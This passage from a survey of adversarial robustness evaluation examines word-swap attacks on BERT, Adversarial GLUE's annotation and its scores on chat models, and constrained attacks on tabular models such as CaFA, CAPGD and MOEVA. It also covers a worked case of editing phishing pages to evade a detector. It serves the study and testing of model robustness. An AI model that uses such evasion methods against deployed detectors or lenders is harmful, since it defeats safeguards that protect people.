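Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of acceptable swaps. With q = 0.24, an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps 5.8%, and one with three 1.4%. Weighting these chances by p(i) gives an overall chance of about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The paper therefore claims that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

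The formula treats swaps in the same text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too high, partly because readers become less tolerant as the number of changes grows. But acceptable swaps may also cluster in certain texts, such as those full of words with close synonyms. In the extreme case, where 24% of the texts contain only acceptable swaps and the rest contain none, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid instead of 4%. Nobody rated the complete texts, so we can't tell from the data which effect is larger.

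In a trial run, the wording of the question led many workers to agree that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. Hauser and colleagues then added an example and a note that the question was about meaning, not about whether both words fit the same context. They also argue that workers who compare two long documents will overlook small changes, so researchers should highlight them. Highlighting is sensible, but it introduces its own bias by directing attention to a difference that an ordinary reader might miss. Without ratings for undisputed synonyms, it is also hard to know how many good swaps would have scored below 5.

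Even if the 4% figure were exact, it would not show that BERT is robust, because a swap can change a review's meaning without changing its sentiment.

Their second line of evidence is stronger. The version of TextFooler they used, like BAE, checked each new text's similarity to the text before the latest swap. Comparing with the original text at the same threshold cut its success rate from 85% to 25% on news and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. With stricter similarity thresholds, the rates fell to 7.5% and 11.1%. Much of BERT's apparent weakness therefore came from loose similarity checks, though they acknowledge that stricter checks also remove some harmless swaps.

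They also report a defence that trains BERT on texts with random word swaps and then sums its outputs over eight randomly altered copies of each input. It brought all the attack success rates below 5%. But they ran the attacks against the model without the second step and applied that step to the finished adversarial texts, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who queries the whole system.

### How Adversarial GLUE uses its annotators

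Wang and colleagues used human judgements to build Adversarial GLUE, a reusable test. It contains altered versions of five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of English language tests. The tasks cover sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP) and whether one text follows from or answers another (MNLI, RTE and QNLI). The examples come from 14 sources: five word-level attacks, five attacks that change or extend whole sentences, and four collections that people wrote by hand or from templates.

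The word-level examples had to pass three stages:

1. The altered text had to fool three models, namely BERT, RoBERTa (a more thoroughly trained relative) and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
2. The attack could change at most 15% of the words.
3. Five annotators labelled the text. At least four had to agree, and the majority label had to match the original.

Annotators qualified by labelling 20 unaltered examples with at least 85% accuracy. The next table shows what happened to 100 successful attacks on SST-2, the sentiment task, at each stage.

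| Attack | Did not fool all three models | Changed too many words | Annotators rejected | Remaining | Rejections as a share of texts annotators saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 63.6 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 63% |
| SememePSO | 58.9 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 9.3 | 65% |
| BERT-Attack | 66.9 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 10.2 | 52% |
| CompAttack | 53.6 | 19.9 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 50% |
| TextBugger | 64.9 | 22.4 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 22% |

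(CompAttack, which Wang and colleagues built themselves, combines typos with several kinds of word swap.)

Filtering removed about 90% of the examples, mostly before anyone read them, although according to the paper's summary around 90% change the meaning or mislead annotators. On SST-2, the two automatic stages removed 78% of the word-level examples and the annotators removed 12%. An example removed automatically may still be valid, since a text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can be a valid example of a mistake by BERT. The annotators rejected 53% of the SST-2 examples they saw and 71% of those from MNLI, which is less extreme than 90% but still a bad result for the attacks.

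Some of these texts would have been rejected even without an attack. On unaltered texts, the qualified annotators averaged 89.2% accuracy on SST-2 and 80.4% on MNLI. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least four of five choose the correct label would be 0.892⁵ + 5 × 0.892⁴ × 0.108 ≈ 91% for SST-2 and about 75% for MNLI, so the rule would reject about 9% of unaltered SST-2 texts and 25% of unaltered MNLI texts. These figures are rough, because majority votes were correct less often than independence predicts. Sentiment is easy for annotators to label, so a validity test that works for sentiment may be much noisier on other tasks.

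Readers handled TextBugger's misspellings best, which fits the earlier evidence that people repair typos easily. Before any filtering, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.50 on TextBugger's SST-2 texts and 0.20 on TextFooler's. It was 0.74 on unaltered texts.

Wang and colleagues also report a "human accuracy" of 87% on the finished SST-2 examples, but this is weak evidence of how clear the examples are. The figure measures how often one randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority, and since at least four of the five had to agree, its expected value could not fall below 80%. Wang and colleagues also did not put 1,760 of the 4,978 test items through the five-annotator check, because they considered the handwritten examples and those with added distracting phrases valid already.

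### What selection for transfer does

The requirement to fool three models may itself have raised the share of invalid texts. Suppose an attack on BERT yields 80 texts that keep their label and 20 that really change it. Competent models will mostly give those 20 the new, correct label, so perhaps 18 of them count as fooling all three. Of the 80 genuine errors, many depend on quirks of BERT, and perhaps only 20 transfer. The invalid share then rises from 20% to 47% (18 of 38) before the annotators see anything. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism would help to explain why three studies disagree so much about TextFooler:

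| Study | What had to hold | Share of TextFooler texts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | one reader gives the original sentiment | 86% |
| Wang and colleagues | four of five readers agree and the majority gives the original sentiment; the text fooled three models | 37% |
| Hauser and colleagues | every swap preserves meaning (extrapolated) | about 4% |

Adversarial GLUE's attack examples were selected for transfer, so all of them had already fooled BERT and RoBERTa models. A score on the test is therefore not a robust accuracy, and close relatives of those models start at a disadvantage. A larger BERT averaged 33.7%, below random guessing, compared with 85.8% on ordinary GLUE. DeBERTa, the best model in the original evaluation, averaged 60.9%.

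Wang and colleagues discuss the objection that a model could top the ranking merely by making different mistakes. They reply that ELECTRA, which was not used to select the examples, scored 41.7%, lower than RoBERTa's 50.2%. This is good evidence that the examples expose weaknesses many models shared in 2021, but it does not show that a high-scoring model would withstand an attack aimed at it.

### Why a fixed test ages

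Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025), in *aiXamine*, ran Adversarial GLUE on chat models in April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of these:

| Model | MNLI | QNLI | QQP | RTE | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 74.4% | 79.1% | 75.6% | 91.4% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% | 87.7% | 67.6% |
| Grok 3 | 53.7% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 90.1% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 77.0% | 71.8% | 90.1% | 66.2% |

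The averages range from 71% to 77%, well above DeBERTa's, but the scores are only roughly comparable. Deniz and colleagues used 576 examples, a number that fits the public development set, while the 2021 scores come from a hidden test set. Testing on the hidden set requires uploading the model, which outsiders cannot do if they can reach it only through a paid interface. Public examples can end up in a model's training data, which would make the model look more robust than it is.

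Format problems can distort the scores in the other direction. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored exactly 0% on both RTE and SST-2. Each task has only two labels, so guessing would give about 50%, and a score of zero suggests that the model's answers were not in the form the test expected. Deniz and colleagues instead take such results as a sign that this kind of training harms robustness.

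A fixed test also becomes less useful over time because it isn't updated to target new models' mistakes. Its examples fooled BERT and RoBERTa in 2021, but a newer model can lack those weaknesses and have others. Researchers responded with AdvGLUE++, a much larger successor with 38,054 examples. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, uses AdvGLUE++ and lists TextBugger, TextFooler and SememePSO among the benchmark's attacks.

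On RTE, the four models in the table scored between 88% and 91% on the original examples and between 43% and 48% on the adversarial ones, slightly worse than guessing. The models may have a serious weakness, or the changes to the text may have made many of the original labels wrong. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but having five annotators label a few hundred of the adversarial texts could.

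## What counts as a valid change to a table row

A reader can tell whether a reworded review is still negative, but few people can tell at a glance whether a row of 30 numbers describes a possible loan applicant. Tests on tables therefore rely on explicit rules, which a program can check exactly. Whether a change counts as valid then depends on which rules the tester chooses.

Take a loan application that a lender's model reads as nine features:

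| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Age | 34 |
| Employment | employed |
| Monthly income | €3,000 |
| Loan amount | €12,000 |
| Mortgage debt | €15,000 |
| Card debt | €3,000 |
| Total debt | €18,000 |
| Length of credit history | 60 months |
| Time since last missed payment | 30 months |

The model correctly predicts that this applicant will repay.

### Four kinds of domain constraint

Domain constraints are rules that a changed row has to obey. With a prime (′) for values in the changed row, the four usual kinds are:

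- **Unchangeable features:** age′ = age.
- **Ranges:** 1,000 ≤ loan′ ≤ 61,000, if those are the smallest and largest loans on offer.
- **Types:** history′ ∈ {0, 1, 2, …}, because the lender counts whole months. In one-hot form, employed′, unemployed′ and retired′ must each be 0 or 1, and employed′ + unemployed′ + retired′ = 1.
- **Relations between features:** total′ = mortgage′ + card′, and perhaps loan′ ≤ 6 × income′, if the lender has such a limit.

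The first rule compares the changed row with the original, while the other three concern the changed row alone. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, treats changed rows that break such rules as invalid financial records rather than realistic adversarial examples.

Relations between features are the easiest rules to break by accident. If an attack raises card debt by €400 and changes nothing else, each number is still ordinary, but total debt is now wrong. Total debt is a derived feature, which the lender calculates from other features. Rajhans and Khawarev argue that a realistic test has to separate derived features from those the attacker controls.

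### Could it exist, could someone produce it, and is the answer the same?

A row that could exist may still be one the attacker cannot produce. Plenty of 29-year-olds have the same finances as this applicant, but the applicant cannot become 29. Applicants can enter any income if they type it into a form, but not if the lender takes it from tax records. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which attacks models of peer-to-peer lending, acknowledges that its attacks do not fully represent such verification or the incentives of real borrowers.

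Changing "employed" to "unemployed" satisfies all the formulas above, and the applicant could make this change by losing their job. But the model may then be right to refuse the loan. Domain constraints cannot show whether the correct answer has changed, because both rows are possible. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, six took steps to preserve the correct answer.

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021), one of the six, lets each feature take only values already seen in the row's original class. If every denial-of-service attack in the data has a high packet rate, a changed version must keep a high rate. This check would accept the switch to "unemployed", because some people who repay their loans are unemployed. It examines one feature at a time, but the correct answer usually depends on the combination of features.

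Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, reject the requirement that a changed row keep its true class. They argue that an attack is a real threat whenever the attacker reaches the goal with a feasible row and within budget.

Their argument is strongest when the row is false. Suppose the applicant is unemployed and should be refused, but claims to have a job. If the model approves the loan, the lender loses money. But approval is still the correct output for that row, because an honest applicant with the same entries would deserve the loan. No model given only these nine features can tell the two applicants apart. The attack success rate is then a useful measure of how much the lender relies on unverified information, but not of how often the model makes errors.

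The most extreme defence is to ignore every feature that an attacker could change. Kireev and colleagues tried this on data about home loans, where they treated 28 of 33 features as changeable. Average accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 50.1% expected from random guessing. On data about Twitter bots, it fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%. The loss of accuracy depends on how much of the useful information lies in features that the tester has declared changeable.

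### Feature space and problem space

The feature space contains the rows that a model can receive. The problem space contains the real things those rows describe, in this case the applicant, the payslips and the bank records. A real attacker changes something in the problem space, and the lender's software turns the result into a row. A feature-space attack starts by finding a row that fools the model, and someone then has to find a real object that produces this row.

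A changed row may satisfy every rule the tester listed and still describe an impossible applicant. Suppose an attack changes the time since the last missed payment from 30 to 66 months. The new value is a whole number within the normal range, and it breaks none of the rules listed above. But the applicant's credit history is only 60 months long, so no bank record could produce the row. The tester left out the rule that the time since the last missed payment can't exceed the length of the credit history.

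*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from phishing detection, where the model's inputs are features computed from a web page. An attack might produce a row in which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Each percentage is possible on its own, but a single page can't have both.

Attacks that edit the web page or program directly avoid this problem, but researchers have to design a new one for each kind of object. These attacks also need the original objects, which may be missing. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that network intrusion datasets do not always include the recorded traffic behind the rows, so testers cannot always rebuild and replay a changed connection. Most general-purpose attacks therefore change feature values directly and use constraints to exclude impossible rows.

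### Writing the rules or mining them

Ranges and types usually follow from how the features were defined, but relations between features take more work. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 19 studies enforced relations explicitly. In 14 of these, people wrote the rules from knowledge of the field. In the other five, software extracted the rules from data, in one case with manual inspection as well. Thirteen studies enforced relations only indirectly, most often by training a generative model on real rows in the hope that it would reproduce those relations. Such models are unreliable, and the review cites a test in which up to 99% of generated rows broke the constraints.

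Sheatsley and colleagues mined rules with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every possible rule and deletes those that any real row breaks. Consider two yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has ever missed a payment (M) and whether the file has a date for the last missed payment (D). The possible rules are "M or D", "M or not D", "not M or D" and "not M or not D". An applicant with both a missed payment and a date breaks the last rule, and an applicant with neither breaks the first, so the algorithm deletes both rules. Together, the two remaining rules mean that the file has a date exactly when the applicant has missed a payment.

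One faulty record can make the algorithm delete a correct rule. If a clerk forgets to enter a date, the algorithm deletes "not M or D", and attacks may then create any number of rows with the same error. With too little data, the algorithm can keep false rules, because it deletes a rule only when a row contradicts it. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from training rows alone, 1.7% of new network records and 0.45% of new phishing rows broke at least one of them.

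Continuous features such as income have to be divided into bins, so the rules cannot detect an impossible change within a bin. The number of possible rules also grows exponentially with the number of features. Sheatsley and colleagues used only the most permissive type of rule, to model the least restricted attacker, and still obtained 5,330 rules for 11 network features.

### How CaFA builds an attack

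CaFA is a system for attacking neural networks that classify table rows. For an original row x with correct label y, it looks for a change δ that meets three conditions:

M(x + δ) ≠ y, x + δ ⊨ T, Cost(δ) ≤ B

M is the model, T is the set of constraints, and B is the limit on the cost of the change. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies".

**Mining.** CaFA's relations are denial constraints, which come from database research. A denial constraint lists conditions that must never all hold for a pair of rows. For any two applicants a and b, one such rule is:

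not (mortgageₐ ≥ mortgage_b and cardₐ > card_b and totalₐ ≤ total_b)

Under this rule, an applicant with at least as much mortgage debt and more card debt than another must have a higher total. CaFA compares the changed row with real training rows. Suppose a training row has a mortgage of €14,000, card debt of €3,000 and a total of €17,000. If an attack raises our applicant's card debt to €3,400 and lowers the total to €16,800, the row breaks the rule. If the attack leaves the total at €18,000, the row passes even though the correct total is €18,400, because rules of this kind can only approximate a sum.

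The mining software tolerates violations in up to 1% of cases, so it does not discard a useful rule because of one forgotten entry. CaFA then ranks the rules and keeps the best. In the main experiments, it kept 5,000 rules and compared the changed row with one training row for each rule.

**Soundness and completeness.** A set of rules is sound if every row it accepts could exist, and complete if it accepts every row that could exist. Nobody has a list of all possible rows, so Ben-Tov and colleagues estimated both properties. For completeness, they measured the share of unaltered test rows that satisfy the rules. For soundness, they took known relations, deliberately broke one in a real row, and measured how often the mined rules rejected the result. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, they found:

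| Rules | Number | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Valiant's rules accepted nearly all real rows but also 92% of the deliberately broken ones. The largest set of denial constraints rejected every broken row but also 86% of the real ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the set with the highest F1 score, 81.2%, which is the harmonic mean of the share of real rows accepted and the share of broken rows rejected.

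The soundness figures are less reliable than they appear, because the test used only four known relations and two of them describe typical clients. One is that students are single and at most 35 years old, which 0.2% of the real rows contradict. The other is that administrative staff have a secondary education. A married student aged 40 is unusual but possible, so a rule set that rejects such a client is too strict, yet it scores higher on soundness.

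**Changing the row.** CaFA's attack, TabPGD, adapts projected gradient descent to mixed features. It starts from a random point near the original row and repeats these steps up to 100 times:

1. It computes the gradient of the model's error and moves each numerical feature by the same share of that feature's range.
2. It rounds features that must be whole numbers.
3. For each categorical feature, it adds up the gradients from all steps so far and chooses the category with the largest sum, so the row always has exactly one employment status.
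4. It moves any value that is out of range, or too far from the original, back to the nearest limit.
5. It stops if the model now misclassifies the row.

The main experiments allowed each numerical feature to change by up to 1/30 of its range. Loan amounts in the example span €60,000, so the loan can change by up to €2,000, in steps of €20. A count that runs from 0 to 12 has a limit of 0.4, so it cannot change at all. The limit does not apply to categories, so the attack can freely switch "employed" to "unemployed".

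An optional stage then reduces the number of changed features, sometimes by half. It scores each feature by gᵢδᵢ/Rᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient, δᵢ the change and Rᵢ the range. It then freezes the feature with the lowest score at its original value and runs TabPGD again.

**Repairing the row.** If the result breaks a mined rule, CaFA gives the row to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. CaFA lets the solver change as few features as a solution requires, up to half of them, and keeps the rest fixed. The repair can undo the attack. On phishing data, it raised the share of rows that satisfied the rules from 50% to 93%, but lowered the share that fooled the network from 94% to 64%. The share that did both rose from 47% to 59%.

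*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) has since used CaFA on another family of models.

### Eleven phishing pages

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether CaFA's rows match real objects. They took 11 recent phishing pages that their network had detected, computed the features of each, and ran several attacks. They then tried to edit each page and its address by hand to match the resulting rows.

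For one page, the recipe required an address with one more character and one fewer digit, and a function that sends form data by email. They put the function in a part of the script that never runs. The page looked and worked as before, but the network no longer detected it. The most successful versions of the attack worked for six of the 11 pages (about 55%).

CaFA did no better with mined denial constraints than without them, as long as it kept the number of changed features small. The mined rules captured simple relations, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the shares of different kinds of links. The test shows that a row can satisfy thousands of mined rules and still not match any page. It cannot rank similar versions of the attack, because with 11 pages, one success more or less changes the rate by nine percentage points.

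### Do constraints make a model robust?

Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that constrained domains are naturally more robust than unconstrained ones such as images. Up to 82% of the rows that ordinary projected gradient descent produced broke the rules the researchers had mined. When they repaired these rows with a solver, the model's accuracy under attack rose by up to 34%.

Adding a rule can only remove rows from the perturbation set, so the true robust accuracy of a given model cannot fall. But Sheatsley and colleagues' method exaggerates how much it rises, because they counted a row as correctly classified when the solver could not repair it. This happened to about 40% of the rows that projected gradient descent produced on the phishing data. A different attack might have found valid adversarial examples for some of them.

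Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by running CaFA with Valiant's rules on the same phishing data. CaFA's feasible success rate, the share of rows that fooled the network and satisfied the rules, was 87.6%, compared with at most 60.0% in the earlier paper. Ordinary projected gradient descent reached 67.1% after they tuned its settings, so some of the gain required no new method. The two papers' rules were not identical because they divided continuous features into bins differently, but this is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Much of the robustness that Sheatsley and colleagues attributed to constraints came from a weak attack.

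However, CaFA's own results show that stricter rules can make a large difference. The same version of the attack had these feasible success rates under the two kinds of rules:

| Data | Valiant's rules | Denial constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 87.6% | 58.5% |
| Bank marketing | 87.8% | 27.3% |
| Income in census data | 83.2% | 32.4% |

(By the paper's formula, the rates are shares of all test rows, so they can include some of the 5% to 14% that the networks misclassified before any attack.)

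The second column does not prove that the networks are safe on bank or census data. On bank data, the solver made only 66% of the rows satisfy the denial constraints, so many attacks again failed because the repair failed. The constraints also reject 12% of real bank rows and 15% of real census rows, so they exclude some changes that could happen. Because Valiant's rules let through most impossible rows, the first column probably overstates the danger. A feasible success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the soundness and completeness of its rules.

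### Limiting the size of a change

A row that satisfies every rule may still differ too much from the original to be a fair test, so most attacks also limit the size of the change. Many use a distance borrowed from work on images. Let Δᵢ be the change in feature i after scaling each numerical feature to the range 0 to 1. The ℓ₀ distance counts the features with Δᵢ ≠ 0, the ℓ₂ distance is √(ΣΔᵢ²), and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest |Δᵢ|.

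Asking for €10,000 instead of €12,000 gives an ℓ₂ distance of 2,000/60,000 ≈ 0.033. Switching from "employed" to "unemployed" changes two one-hot slots by 1 each, which gives a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41. The second distance is 42 times as large because of the encoding and the range of loans on offer. This ratio doesn't measure how hard either change is to make or how much it should matter to the lender.

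Kireev and colleagues replace distance with the attacker's cost. In their attacks, the total is the sum of the costs for each changed feature:

c(x, x′) = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

Costs can differ by direction, since raising a reported income may take a forged document while lowering it takes none. A cost-bounded attack succeeds if it changes the prediction for at most ε. This treats all successes as equal, so Kireev and colleagues also define the attacker's utility as the gain minus the cost:

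u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

A utility-bounded attack must reach a minimum profit τ. If the changes do not affect the gain, this is the same as giving each row its own budget, ε(x) = g(x) − τ.

Suppose an unemployed applicant who doesn't intend to repay can get a €12,000 loan with a forged payslip that costs €800. The applicant makes €11,200. Using the same forgery to get a €500 loan would lose €300. An evaluation with a fixed budget of €1,000 counts both as successes, even though only the first is worth attempting.

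Their algorithm finds such changes by altering one feature at a time, choosing the option that most increases the model's score per unit of cost. It needs no gradients, so it also works on decision trees. Its examples cost 1.8 times the minimum on average. The median example achieved the minimum, but a few cost more than 100 times the minimum.

The choice of limit can change which model looks better. On the home-loan data, training against cost-bounded attacks gave little protection against attackers who seek profit, and with one setting it increased their profit. Training against utility-bounded attacks helped in both cases. But these experiments allowed any positive number and any category for the changeable features, and treated those features as independent. CaFA enforces the relations between features that these experiments largely leave out, but it uses a generic stand-in for cost,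 which they measure carefully.

### Closeness as TabAttackBench measures it

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, take the view that Kireev and colleagues reject, that a good adversarial example should be hard to notice. They ran five attacks from research on images against four models on 11 datasets, and measured four properties:

- **Proximity** is the distance from the original row, reported as ℓ₂.
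- **Sparsity** is the number of changed features, or ℓ₀.
- **Deviation** is √(ΔV⁻¹Δᵀ), where V describes how the features vary together in the data. If people with higher incomes usually borrow more, raising both counts as a smaller deviation than raising the loan alone. He and colleagues report the share of rows above a statistical threshold for outliers.
- **Sensitivity** is Σ|Δᵢ|/SDᵢ, where SDᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i. A change counts for more in a feature on which applicants barely differ.

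Lower values are better for all four. The fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent (PGD) and a similar iterative attack, BIM, usually fooled the models most often. However, on numerical datasets they changed 80% to 100% of the features in most cases, and on census data nearly all the rows they produced were outliers. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which look for the smallest change that fools the model, stayed much closer to the original rows. On the census data, 20% to 46% of DeepFool's rows and 14% to 34% of Carlini-Wagner's were outliers. Carlini-Wagner often failed to fool the model, so He and colleagues rate DeepFool as the best compromise.

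This ranking depends on two choices in the benchmark. When comparing closeness, He and colleagues let the first three attacks move every feature by up to 0.3 of its range, nine times CaFA's limit. That would be €18,000 for the loan amount, so large distances and many outliers are unsurprising.

They also combine the four measures into one score with a harmonic mean, so that a weakness in any measure would show. But the smallest values dominate a harmonic mean, and lower values are better on these measures, so one excellent result can hide three bad ones. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.01, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 is about 0.04.

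None of the four measures shows whether a row could exist. PGD was the only attack that consistently changed categorical features, altering about half of the one-hot slots. He et al. suggest that its projection step lets it move through categories effectively. A simpler explanation is its random start, which adds noise to every slot. If the attack then clips values to between 0 and 1, about half of the slots return to their original value and the rest become fractions. These measures would count a change to 0.8 employed and 0.2 retired as small, even though no real applicant could have those values.

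### How often studies enforce the rules

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, of which 44 addressed feasibility in some way. Thirty-eight enforced constraints on ranges or types, which the review groups together as structural constraints. Unchangeable features were addressed in 33 studies and relations between features in 28. Only 13 studies, about a quarter of the total, handled all three groups. A study counted as addressing a constraint even if its rules were unsound or incomplete. The review also left out attacks that edit the original object before software turns it into a row, so it provides little evidence about practice in the problem space.

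Some newer work still does not fully enforce constraints. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tests large pretrained models for tables on network data, leaves rules about which features can change, their types and ranges, and how they relate to each other to future evaluations. Running time is not always an obstacle to enforcing constraints, since *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found that doing so added little to the total time of its attacks.

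## Attacks that search for valid table rows

CaFA first looks for a row that fools the model and then repairs it, and the repair can undo the attack. Other attacks account for the constraints throughout the search. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers at the University of Luxembourg developed four of these, called CPGD, MOEVA, CAPGD and CAA.

### CPGD: a penalty for every broken rule

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, introduced constrained projected gradient descent, or CPGD. It turns each constraint into a penalty, which is zero if the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

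- For the rule a = b, the penalty is |a − b|.
- For a ≤ b, it is max(0, a − b).
- If a feature must take one of several values, it is the distance to the nearest of them.
- If two rules must both hold, their penalties add up. If either one is enough, only the smaller penalty counts.

The loan applicant from the previous section earns €3,000 a month and has €15,000 of mortgage debt and €3,000 of card debt. Suppose an attack raises the card debt to €3,400 but leaves total debt at €18,000, and raises the loan to €18,500, above the lender's limit of six times monthly income. The penalty is |18,000 − 18,400| = 400 for the wrong total plus max(0, 18,500 − 18,000) = 500 for the oversized loan, or 900 altogether.

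CPGD follows the gradient of this quantity upwards:

L(x) = ℓ(h(x), y) − Σᵢ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

Here ℓ is the error of model h on row x, y is the correct label, and the ωᵢ are the constraints. After each step, CPGD pulls the row back within the distance limit ε, as ordinary projected gradient descent does.

The two parts of L can conflict. On loan data from Lending Club, a US lending platform, CPGD found rows that satisfied the constraints for 61.7% of applications and rows that fooled a neural network for 22.0%, but rows that did both for only 9.9%. Ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the network on 22.2%, but never with a valid row.

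### CAPGD: larger steps and a repair

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduces CAPGD, which keeps CPGD's penalties but changes the search. CAPGD starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if L has risen in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint, or if the best value of L has stopped improving. It also uses momentum, so each move combines three quarters of the new gradient step with one quarter of the previous move. CAPGD runs from two starting points, the original row and a random row within the limit, in case the first run gets stuck among invalid rows.

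The last change is a repair after every step. If a constraint defines one feature exactly in terms of others, CAPGD overwrites that feature with the value the constraint gives. In the Lending Club data, the monthly instalment I follows from the loan L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

One step might look like this:

| | Loan | Monthly interest | Months | Instalment |
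|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | €12,000 | 1% | 36 | €398.57 |
| After the gradient step | €11,600 | 1% | 36 | €380.00 |
| After the repair | €11,600 | 1% | 36 | €385.29 |

The gradient step lowers the loan and the instalment as if they were independent, but no €11,600 loan on these terms has an instalment of €380. The repair undoes part of the change, and CAPGD then measures the model's error on the corrected row. Because the repair comes after the distance check, it can push a row over the distance limit, so the attack has to check the distance again at the end.

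When Simonetto and colleagues removed the repair, CAPGD became weaker only on the loan data. The repair acts only on equalities, so it makes sense that removing it did not weaken the attack on their phishing data, where the rules are inequalities (a hostname cannot be longer than the whole address) and conditions (an address that contains "http" must contain a slash).

The step size mattered more. Removing CAPGD's adaptive steps raised one model's robust accuracy by 32.1 percentage points. CPGD's step schedule looks badly suited to the ten iterations used in this comparison. By the published formula, the step size starts at a tenth of the permitted distance ε and shrinks tenfold at every iteration. If each step is as long as the schedule says, all ten together cover at most about 11% of ε. CPGD's poor results may therefore have little to do with its penalties.

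### MOEVA: evolving a population of rows

MOEVA, which the 2021 paper introduced alongside CPGD, needs the model's score but no gradient, so it also works on decision trees. It scores every changed row on three measures, where lower is better: the model's confidence in the original class, the distance from the original row, and the total penalty for broken constraints. The attack succeeds if a row flips the prediction, stays within the distance limit and has a penalty of zero.

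The population starts as identical copies of the original row, which already satisfies every rule. In each round, MOEVA creates new rows by combining feature values from two existing ones and then changing some values at random, keeping each feature within its range and leaving unchangeable features alone. It chooses which rows survive by comparing penalty, confidence and distance separately. Suppose three rows have no penalty. Row A has a confidence of 0.60 and a distance of 0.2, row B has 0.45 and 0.3, and row C has 0.65 and 0.3. Row C is dropped because A has both lower confidence and a smaller distance. A and B both stay because A has the smaller distance and B has the lower confidence. CPGD instead adds error and penalties together, which fixes in advance how much error makes up for a broken rule.

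With the usual settings, MOEVA runs for 100 rounds and creates 100 rows per round, or 10,000 rows per input. In the 2021 experiments, it succeeded on 97.5% of the loan applications against the neural network, compared with 9.9% for CPGD. Against a random forest trained on the same data, MOEVA succeeded on 41.5%.

Simonetto and colleagues also tried to defend models by adding constraints. They gave the network extra yes-or-no features, each recording whether exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average, and required the attack to keep these consistent with the existing features. MOEVA's success rate on the loan network fell to 80.4%. But a lender's software would calculate the extra features itself, so every real application would satisfy the new constraints, and a repair step like CAPGD's could fill in the correct values. The defence probably hinders MOEVA's random changes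 more than it would hinder an applicant.

### CAA: the fast attack first, then the thorough one

CAA, short for constrained adaptive attack, runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA on the rows that CAPGD failed to break.

Simonetto and colleagues tested it against five kinds of neural network on four datasets: phishing pages, Lending Club loans, intensive-care patients and network traffic. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, as language models do. RLN adjusts how strongly training restrains each weight, STG learns which features to ignore, and VIME learns partly from unlabelled rows. The attacks could change each row by an ℓ₂ distance of at most 0.5.

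They attacked only the class that matters most in each dataset, such as phishing pages or loans that borrowers failed to repay. (The patients who died are an odd choice, since it is hard to see who would attack that model.) Robust accuracy here is therefore the share of, say, phishing pages that the model still detects under attack. These are some of the results:

| Data and model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Seconds: CAPGD, MOEVA, CAA |
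|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 1, 75, 17 |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% | 2, 90, 73 |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 5, 124, 83 |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 1, 49, 13 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 5, 77, 25 |

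Testing with CPGD alone would have made the first model look robust. Neither CAPGD nor MOEVA is always the stronger attack, and across all the experiments each broke hundreds of rows that the other did not. CAA saves the most time when CAPGD breaks most of the rows. Against STG, which resists CAPGD fairly well, CAA takes nearly as long as MOEVA.

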